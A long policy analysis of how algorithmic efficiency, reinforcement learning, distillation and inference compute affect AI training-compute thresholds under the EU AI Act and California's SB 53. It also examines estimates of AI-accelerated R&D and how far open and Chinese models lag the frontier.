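|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

Each row is based on four models. The method assumes that k never changes, so a better algorithm improves efficiency by the same factor at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that this assumption is wrong for the biggest improvements, and Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test it.

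### Why the numbers differ

Two estimates from 2026 are even further apart. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods from 2019 to 2025 and measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year. After reviewing the literature for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guessed about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. His review also lists a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher with a median of 16-fold.

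| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time to a tenfold gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 5.1 years | Easy benchmarks, small experiments |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 3.1 years | Loss, compared with LSTMs, extrapolated |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8 | 2.2 years | Loss, published models |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 1.3 years | Many benchmarks, published models |
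| Epoch AI | 10 | 1 year | Judgment, including post-training |

The low figures come from controlled experiments and the high ones from models that companies released. Experiments isolate the cause of a gain, but they leave out whatever the experimenters didn't try or couldn't afford to test at scale. Released models reflect everything their developers did, including reinforcement learning and training on other models' outputs. Developers also target popular benchmarks, so scores may rise faster than general ability. Patel and Han mostly used multiple-choice questions and expect that coding or problem-solving tests would have given very different numbers.

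Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three sources that all imply costs halve every six to eight months. Two concern training efficiency and the third concerns the cost of running finished models, so they don't confirm each other.

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with the same training compute. This comparison avoids most of the statistics and implies an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. For finished models, that seems a more reasonable planning range than tenfold a year, which would imply a millionfold gain over the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Anson Ho himself finds a gain that large hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. For pretraining alone, the evidence fits a rate towards the bottom of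 the 2- to 5-fold range, or below it.

### Current sources of gain

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which uses a tenth of its 120 billion parameters on each token, took about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If it had used every parameter on each token, training would have taken about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

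Based on other researchers' results, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this tenfold saving in operations yields an efficiency gain of about twofold. The gain is smaller than the saving because a model that used all 120 billion parameters every time would be better. The developer also needs enough memory to hold all the experts, including the idle ones.

Data selection appears to improve efficiency more than model design does. A developer starts with a copy of much of the public web, removes duplicates, and trains a classifier to predict which documents will improve a model. Patel and Han compared the effects of data and model design by choosing a representative public dataset and model recipe from each year and training models on combinations of the two. Their oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest,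 UltraFineWeb, uses a classifier to filter scrapes of the whole web. At 10^19 FLOP, the change in data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and the change in model design improved it by a factor of 3.7.

These gains don't simply multiply either. Their product is 44, but moving from the 2019 data and design to those of 2025 gave a combined gain of about 15 times. The figure of 1.57 times a year comes from that combined gain.

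The factor of 12 may also shrink at the frontier. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, while large ones can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering would also leave so little data for a large model that training would have to repeat the same pages dozens of times. Gundlach and colleagues, who ran no dataset experiments of their own, cite a 2024 study by Li, Fang and colleagues, who found that most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP but claim a factor of 10 for their own new dataset. Patel and Han also think their method undervalues model design, whose main contribution was to make very large runs possible. A change that stops training from collapsing on a big cluster may save no compute in a small experiment.

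Filtering can only improve a fixed supply of text so far, so developers increasingly have models write or rewrite training text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that the shift from raw web pages to processed and synthetic text explains most of the efficiency gain, but also notes signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data and call its effectiveness a crucial open question. Part of its apparent benefit arises because researchers usually leave out the compute used to train and run the model that wrote the text. The AI Act includes some of this omitted compute by counting the generation of synthetic data.

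Changes to attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones, mostly save memory or data movement rather than training operations. Full attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention makes only some of these comparisons, which does reduce the operation count for long texts. Grouped-query attention, which Meta used in Llama 3, and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead shrink the KV cache, making the finished model cheaper to run. FlashAttention reorders the calculation to move less data between the chip and its memory, which raises utilisation without changing the operation count. Patel and Han's measurements do not count the cache savings, which can be very valuable to a company serving millions of users.

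Optimizers set how far each parameter moves after every batch of data. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent, uses one step size for all parameters, while Adam adapts the step to each parameter's recent gradients. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the choice of optimizer made less than a twofold difference in efficiency, and the gap between these two did not seem to grow with scale. Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts whole grids of parameters together, is starting to displace Adam's successor AdamW, according to Millidge. Gundlach and colleagues covered innovations only through 2023, so their estimate doesn't include Muon.

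### AI systems that do the research

All these rates describe a period when people did nearly all the research. In 2026 the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI had started to speed up the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for such work, though companies give it free access to their models.

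METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

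METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If compute growth did not speed up, efficiency gains must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The factor depends on how much algorithms contributed to the earlier growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. When total growth doubles and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must contribute 3 times as much as before if they had supplied half of the earlier growth, or 2.5 times as much if they had supplied two-thirds.

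These factors apply to growth rates, so their effect compounds. If an efficiency gain of 3-fold a year sped up by a factor of 2.5, it would become nearly 16-fold a year. With the lower estimate of 1.4 for overall acceleration, and assuming an even split between algorithms and compute, it would become about 7-fold. Both figures include post-training, because the index measures finished models, so neither shows how much of the change came from pretraining.

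The cause of the acceleration is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found that the pace of progress nearly doubled from about April 2024. A new training method can evidently produce an acceleration of this size without AI doing the research, and METR thinks that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The Rosetta study's test also detected acceleration an average of 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. METR had more evidence than one index, but readers can't see most of it.

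Including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone are also consistent with Anthropic having made one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which a regulator would need most to adjust a compute threshold. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic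 that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Compute for experiments may explain part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone would then speed up progress by 46%, while doubling both would double it. A company whose researchers start producing more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them, and accounting for this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute. A training-compute threshold does not restrict it, because the threshold applies to the operations behind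 one model, and a developer can run thousands of small experiments that are each far below 10^25 FLOP.

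## Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference compute

A developer can make a model much more capable without improving its pretraining. Reinforcement learning trains the pretrained model further, distillation trains it on a stronger model's outputs, and longer reasoning lets it use more compute on each question. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on a broad capability index, although the two were almost equally good at predicting text. Compute thresholds cover most of the compute used for reinforcement learning, some of the compute used for distillation, and none of the compute used to serve users.

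### Equal loss, unequal capability

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining losses of their successive models, which developers usually keep secret. OpenAI's chief scientist published first and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's losses and with capability scores for both companies' models (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

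The figures below are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. The last column adds public scores from Epoch AI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
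| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024, "3.6") | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

The losses are comparable only within one company, because OpenAI measured its models' losses on a private collection of its code. Better pretraining took GPT-4.5 about 10 points above GPT-4o, while o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Routine updates seem unlikely to explain o3's gain, since Epoch AI's score for GPT-4o rose by only 1.5 points between its May and November 2024 versions. The ranking of o1 above GPT-4.5 is also unlikely to be noise, because Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two don't overlap.

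The extra training accounts for only part of the 22 points, however. Epoch AI tested o1 and o3 at their "high" reasoning settings, so those models used more computation on each question than GPT-4o did. Reinforcement learning trained them to use that computation well, and the published scores don't separate the effect of the training from that of the added computation.

Over longer periods, capability does rise as loss falls. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2, the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.279 to 0.237 and their capability score rose from 140.5 to 179.4. But the relationship is loose. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 has a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

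The capability gained from a given drop in pretraining loss also changes. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The capability index did not speed up nearly as much, as 机器之心 notes.

### How reinforcement learning uses compute

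To train a model to reason, a developer gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or software bugs that come with tests. The model attempts each problem, say, 16 times, and a grader scores the attempts. Training then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Over many problems, the model learns to work at length, check its steps and abandon approaches that fail. In a Cornell University talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) says that post-training began to centre on large-scale reinforcement learning with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025.

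The developer spends reinforcement learning compute before release, and every later use of the model benefits. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and pretrains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At about 10 operations per parameter per token, reinforcement learning on 2 trillion tokens of attempts would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 17%. Matching the pretraining compute would take 12 trillion tokens of attempts.

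Leading developers rarely publish how they divide their compute. Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Pretraining's share falls from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while the share for post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

These shares cover everything the two companies run, including experiments and discarded runs, so reinforcement learning's share of any one model's training compute could differ from eight-ninths. Pretraining's share fell, but the compute used for it still grew if total compute grew more than tenfold over the period. If the shares measure chip time, they overstate reinforcement learning's share of operations, because chips run far below their peak speed when they generate text.

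Some of the compute goes to work that doesn't update the model's parameters. Lambert cites a day of training at Microsoft AI in which the median attempt at a software engineering problem took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 7 minutes and one turn in mathematics and science. When a program can't grade an attempt, another language model often does. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models' reasoning uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. A regulator who estimated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens would miss the compute used for grading and monitoring.

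Reinforcement learning can more than make up for less total training compute. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scores about 13 points higher on the public index. OpenAI could in principle have gained more by applying the same post-training to GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI explains that scaling post-training requires many high-quality training problems and extensive testing, especially on large new models, and that competitors left OpenAI little time for either. Time, testing and the supply of training problems therefore limit this kind of progress, as well as compute.

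The spread of reinforcement learning may also explain part of the acceleration at Anthropic that METR tentatively attributed mostly to AI-assisted research. In a 2026 comment, nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, 2024) pointed out that progress at OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up only once, by about twofold. OpenAI's speed-up came in 2024 with its first reasoning models, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, so Anthropic's could have had the same cause as OpenAI's.

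Anthropic's figures fit this only partly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained 7.6 points at constant loss by February 2025, well before Anthropic's trend changed. The loss of Anthropic's models then fell to 0.250 by April 2026, so its pretraining was improving as well.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. The student can learn more from each token if it also gets the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the alternatives. For example, a written answer completes "The capital of Australia is" with a single word. The teacher's probabilities might be 95% for Canberra and 4% for Sydney, which would also teach the student that Sydney is a much more likely mistake than Paris.

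In on-policy distillation, the student model, rather than the teacher, generates the text. The teacher assesses every token, so the student gets detailed corrections of its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, often gives only one score for an attempt thousands of tokens long.

Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models compares reinforcement learning with distillation on a model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and brought the model to 67.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation from a larger model took 1,800 GPU-hours and brought it to 74.4%. DeepSeek also got better results from distillation on the same test. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% after training on R1's outputs, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the same starting model.

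Neither comparison includes the cost of training the teacher. The savings are real for a developer that already has one, but they understate the computation on which the student's ability depends. How much of the teacher's compute belongs in the student's total is a question of measurement, and the answer can change the total tenfold. Take an invented case in which a teacher with 100 billion active parameters took 10^25 FLOP to train and then writes a trillion tokens for a student:

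| What the student's total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| The above, plus writing the teacher's answers | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| The above, plus the teacher's training | 1.12 × 10^25 |

The largest total covers all the compute that contributed to the student, but it is a poor guide to what the student can do. A student with a billion parameters would also have a total above 10^25 FLOP, despite being far weaker than its teacher. If the teacher had ten students, each student's total would include the same 10^25 FLOP. The smallest total can understate the student's ability, since the student may be much better than other models trained with 10^24 FLOP. The middle total is consistent with how regulators treat other synthetic data, but a developer who buys answers from another company may not know the size of the model that generated them.

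The case for counting the teachers' compute is stronger for a training method that became common in 2026. Lambert describes developers training several specialist models from a shared starting point, using reinforcement learning in a different field for each, and then distilling them all into one final model. Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo-V2-Flash. DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and recent GPT models also use it. If ten specialists each took 10^24 FLOP and the final distillation took 10^23, leaving out the specialists would omit 99% of the post-training compute. Developers train these specialists to build one model, so including their compute wouldn't count the same operations for many students.

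### More computation per answer

A developer can also use more compute after training, each time the model answers a request. One method is to have a reasoning model write a longer chain of thought before it answers. Another is repeated sampling, in which the model makes many attempts and the operator keeps the best one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success.

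Real problems vary in difficulty, and more attempts don't help much with those beyond a model's ability. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues had a DeepSeek model try to fix real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. In the second figure, a bug counts as fixed if any attempt passed the tests, so repeated sampling works best where answers are easy to check.

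Researchers have measured a few exchange rates between training and inference compute:

- **Board games.** Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play Hex. A program with 10 times as much training compute needed about a fifteenth as much compute during play to perform equally well.
- **Mathematics.** Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that a small language model with extra inference compute could outperform one 14 times its size, with the total operations held equal. This worked on problems that the small model could already sometimes solve. On the hardest ones, more pretraining was the better use of compute.

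Neither study covers a 2026 frontier model, and the rate depends on the task. But the figure from Hex can illustrate the difference between training compute, which is used once, and inference compute, which is used on every task. Suppose one model takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and 10^15 FLOP to complete a task. A second takes a tenth as much to train and 15 times as much per task. The second uses 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP less in training and 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP more on each task, so its total compute overtakes the first model's after about 3.2 billion tasks.

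Inference takes chip time every time a model is used. An H100 that generates text at 10% of its peak speed takes about 10 seconds to perform 10^15 operations and 150 seconds to perform 15 times as many. Completing a million tasks an hour would take about 2,800 H100s at the lower number of operations per task and about 42,000 at the higher. Someone who wants a handful of very good answers can run heavy inference on a few chips, but a company or country that wants to use it at scale still needs a large stock of them.

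Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 improved with more inference compute only up to roughly the amount they had used per task in training. If a model's longest chains of thought in training ran to 100,000 tokens, extending them to a million would not have helped. Some newer models keep improving beyond that point, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

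Tillman measures this ceiling by finding the task size below which 99% of the training compute falls, then working out how many times that amount the model can use before its performance levels off. The ceiling is probably higher in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress. A higher ceiling makes safety testing harder, because a test with an ordinary amount of compute may not show what the model can do with 100 times as much.

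### Which operations the rules count

Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act says that training compute covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that a developer applies to an earlier model.

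| Operations | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted, though not named | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate teacher model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Answering users' questions | Not counted | Not counted |

The EU and California laws both count pretraining and reinforcement learning, so a developer's total doesn't depend on where it draws the line between them. How to count supporting work is less clear. Grading the model's attempts helps improve the model, so it seems to fall under the EU's wording. Monitoring for misbehaviour arguably doesn't, since its purpose is safety. In California, training specialist teachers might count as reinforcement learning applied to an earlier model, or the teachers might be separate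 models with their own totals.

Whether the EU counts inference compute also depends on its purpose. The EU counts the operations a model uses to write an answer for its own training, but not those it uses to write the same answer for a customer. The recital does not say whether the operations count if the developer later trains on the answers it gave to customers.

The rules for later modifications depend on who makes them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat further development by the original provider as part of the same model's life, even after release. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. SB 53 applies to developers who have themselves used, or intend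 to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model, so lightly fine-tuning someone else's frontier model doesn't make a company a frontier developer.

The Commission's one-third threshold is high compared with the extra compute used to make early reasoning models. By DeepSeek's own figures, turning its V3 model into R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to train V3. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 39.2% to 79.8%. If another company had made the same change to V3, it would have used about a sixth of the compute needed to meet the Commission's test.

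## Whether efficiency gains favour leaders or followers

DeepSeek's step from V3 to R1 took so little computation that a much smaller company could have done it. But the largest developers can use the same methods and have more chips to run them on. Efficiency gains therefore let more developers reach existing capabilities while also helping the leaders move ahead. In 2026 the best Chinese and open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) trailed the American leaders by roughly four to eight months on most measures, much less than the difference in training compute would suggest. It is unclear whether the gap is still closing.

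### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training compute. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, and the developer's algorithms turn those operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

As hardware gets cheaper (raising f_h) and algorithms improve (raising f_a), reaching a given performance takes less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

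If a dangerous capability appears once models reach a certain performance, the developer with the largest budget reaches it first. A few years later mid-sized companies can afford to train such a model, and eventually individuals can. By then the largest developer has moved on to capabilities that nobody else has. Regulating the few biggest spenders therefore covers new dangers when they first appear, but only until smaller developers can train models with the same capabilities. Some dangers may never follow this order, because specialised models can need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train.

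The leaders' advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves them. In contests such as financial trading, however, being slightly better than a rival can be worth a great deal.

### How long a follower takes

Suppose a leader trains with C operations and a follower with C/r. If algorithms improve g-fold a year and both developers have them, the follower's effective compute after t years is (C/r) × g^t. The follower reaches the leader's present level when this equals C, which means that g^t = r and

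t = ln r / ln g

| Leader's compute advantage (r) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |

If r compares budgets in dollars, cheaper hardware also helps the follower. With g = 3 and performance per dollar growing at its recent rate of 49% a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's money would need 1.5 years instead of 2.1.

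The formula assumes constant budgets, but budgets have changed. If the follower's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach the leader's present level in 1.1 years at g = 3. But if the leader's compute grew faster, r would rise, and each doubling of r adds about 0.6 years to the lag at the follower's original budget. The formula also assumes that everyone gets better algorithms at the same time and that those algorithms help equally at every scale. Finally, Pilz and colleagues' basic model counts only the capabilities of models that developers train themselves, not those they gain by downloading, stealing or distilling another developer's model.

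The formula also gives the growth rate that a given lag implies. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trailed by only four months, its effective compute would have to be growing a thousandfold a year. Nobody has estimated a rate close to that.

### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that large budgets will eventually stop buying much of an advantage. They start from a scaling law in which loss falls towards a floor of 1.7:

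loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

Two developers each begin with $1,000, which buys 10^20 FLOP. The "meek" one spends $1,000 on every new model, while the leader increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, for both of them. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. The gap in loss peaks after

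ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

and then declines. Working through their equation gives these figures:

| Years from the start | Leader's compute advantage | Gap in loss | Time by which the meek developer trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6-fold | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3.3 | 70-fold | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 340,000-fold | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 10^11-fold | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

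The last two columns show that the gap in loss almost disappears, because both models approach the same floor, while the meek developer falls about half a year further behind every year. Whether this counts as convergence depends on how much the last few hundredths of loss matter.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson think that small differences in loss matter little for many purposes. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so they eventually converge too. But the leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. The researchers also acknowledge that models with nearly the same average loss can differ in a whole skill, such as arithmetic, and that reinforcement learning may break the pattern. Reinforcement learning has already weakened the link between loss and capability, as o3's large lead over GPT-4o showed.

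Their data support convergence more for people who use models than for people who train them. Among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best quickly approached the best at any price. For small models, a rough proxy for small training budgets, the gap with the best models stayed constant or grew. This difference makes sense because users benefit from larger training runs without paying for them. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper, a user can run a model 10 times as large for the same money, and training that model with proportionately more data takes 100 times as much compute.

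### What leaders keep for themselves

Some of the best evidence against convergence comes from later experiments by the same three researchers and other colleagues, in which the biggest efficiency gains grew with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. At the frontier, the gain from better algorithms was in the thousands.

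The effect is smaller for a follower only a factor of ten behind. If an algorithm's gain grows as C^0.4, a follower with a tenth of the compute gains 2.5 times less from it. The leader's effective advantage becomes 25-fold instead of 10-fold, and the lag at g = 3 rises from 2.1 to 2.9 years. Large developers may also discover such algorithms first, because a method that works best at scale can look unpromising in a small experiment.

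If secrecy means that followers get every new method six months late, their lag grows by six months. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, information leaks or someone else has the same idea. OpenAI can also read DeepSeek's papers without giving DeepSeek access to its own internal ones. And if AI systems have started to speed up research, as METR found at Anthropic, the developer with the best unreleased model gets most of the benefit.

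### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. That is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The run took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format (FP8). Each chip therefore averaged about 330 trillion operations per second, a third of its 16-bit peak and a sixth of its 8-bit peak. An outsider who assumed 40% utilisation at the 8-bit peak would have estimated 8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the real total.

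DeepSeek valued the chip time at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.6 million. Its technical report excludes earlier research and experiments from this figure, which also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying a cluster. The total is closer to what a company would pay to repeat the final run if it already knew how to train the model, though many people took it for the full cost of creating the model.

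Nvidia designed the H800, which has slower links between chips than the H100, to comply with US export rules. When R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, some commentators concluded that the controls had failed because a Chinese company had come close to the American leaders despite them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a supporter of the controls, replied that training costs had already been falling about fourfold a year and that V3 was roughly in line with that trend.

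Epoch AI's database allows a rough check of this reply. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, which used an earlier version of the data.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 (speculative) | 130 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
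| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Released 21 months after GPT-4, V3 outscored it with less than a sixth of the compute. Just matching GPT-4 with that much compute would have implied an efficiency gain of 2.9-fold a year, so this result fits the existing trend. V3 also used about an eighth as much compute as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out only six months earlier. Even a sixfold yearly gain would have cut the compute requirement by a factor of only 2.4 in that time, so the gap with Claude is larger than the trend would predict. The estimate of Claude's compute may be wrong, or V3 may have been ahead of the trend.

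DeepSeek's next year is a good example of the performance effect. V3.2 scored 13 points higher than V3 with only 27% more training compute.

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is harder to reconcile with the lag formula. By these estimates, GPT-5 used 11 times as much compute as K2.5, so at g = 6 a follower should have needed 16 months to match GPT-5. But K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, and Moonshot's next model, K2.6, scored slightly higher than GPT-5 at eight months.

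### Measured gaps

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025. The largest gap was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. For open-weight models, it found an average lag of three months up to October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar measurement from October 2026.

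| Source | Models and period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight, hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
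| Epoch AI | Open-weight, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The three- and four-month figures are probably too low. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it outscores the older leader in at least 5% of resampled data, which is a lenient test. Requiring the open model to actually score higher would raise the 2026 lag to six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is close to CAISI's estimate.

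Followers also do better on tests they choose themselves. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI used some non-public tests, which developers can't train for. V4 Pro came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

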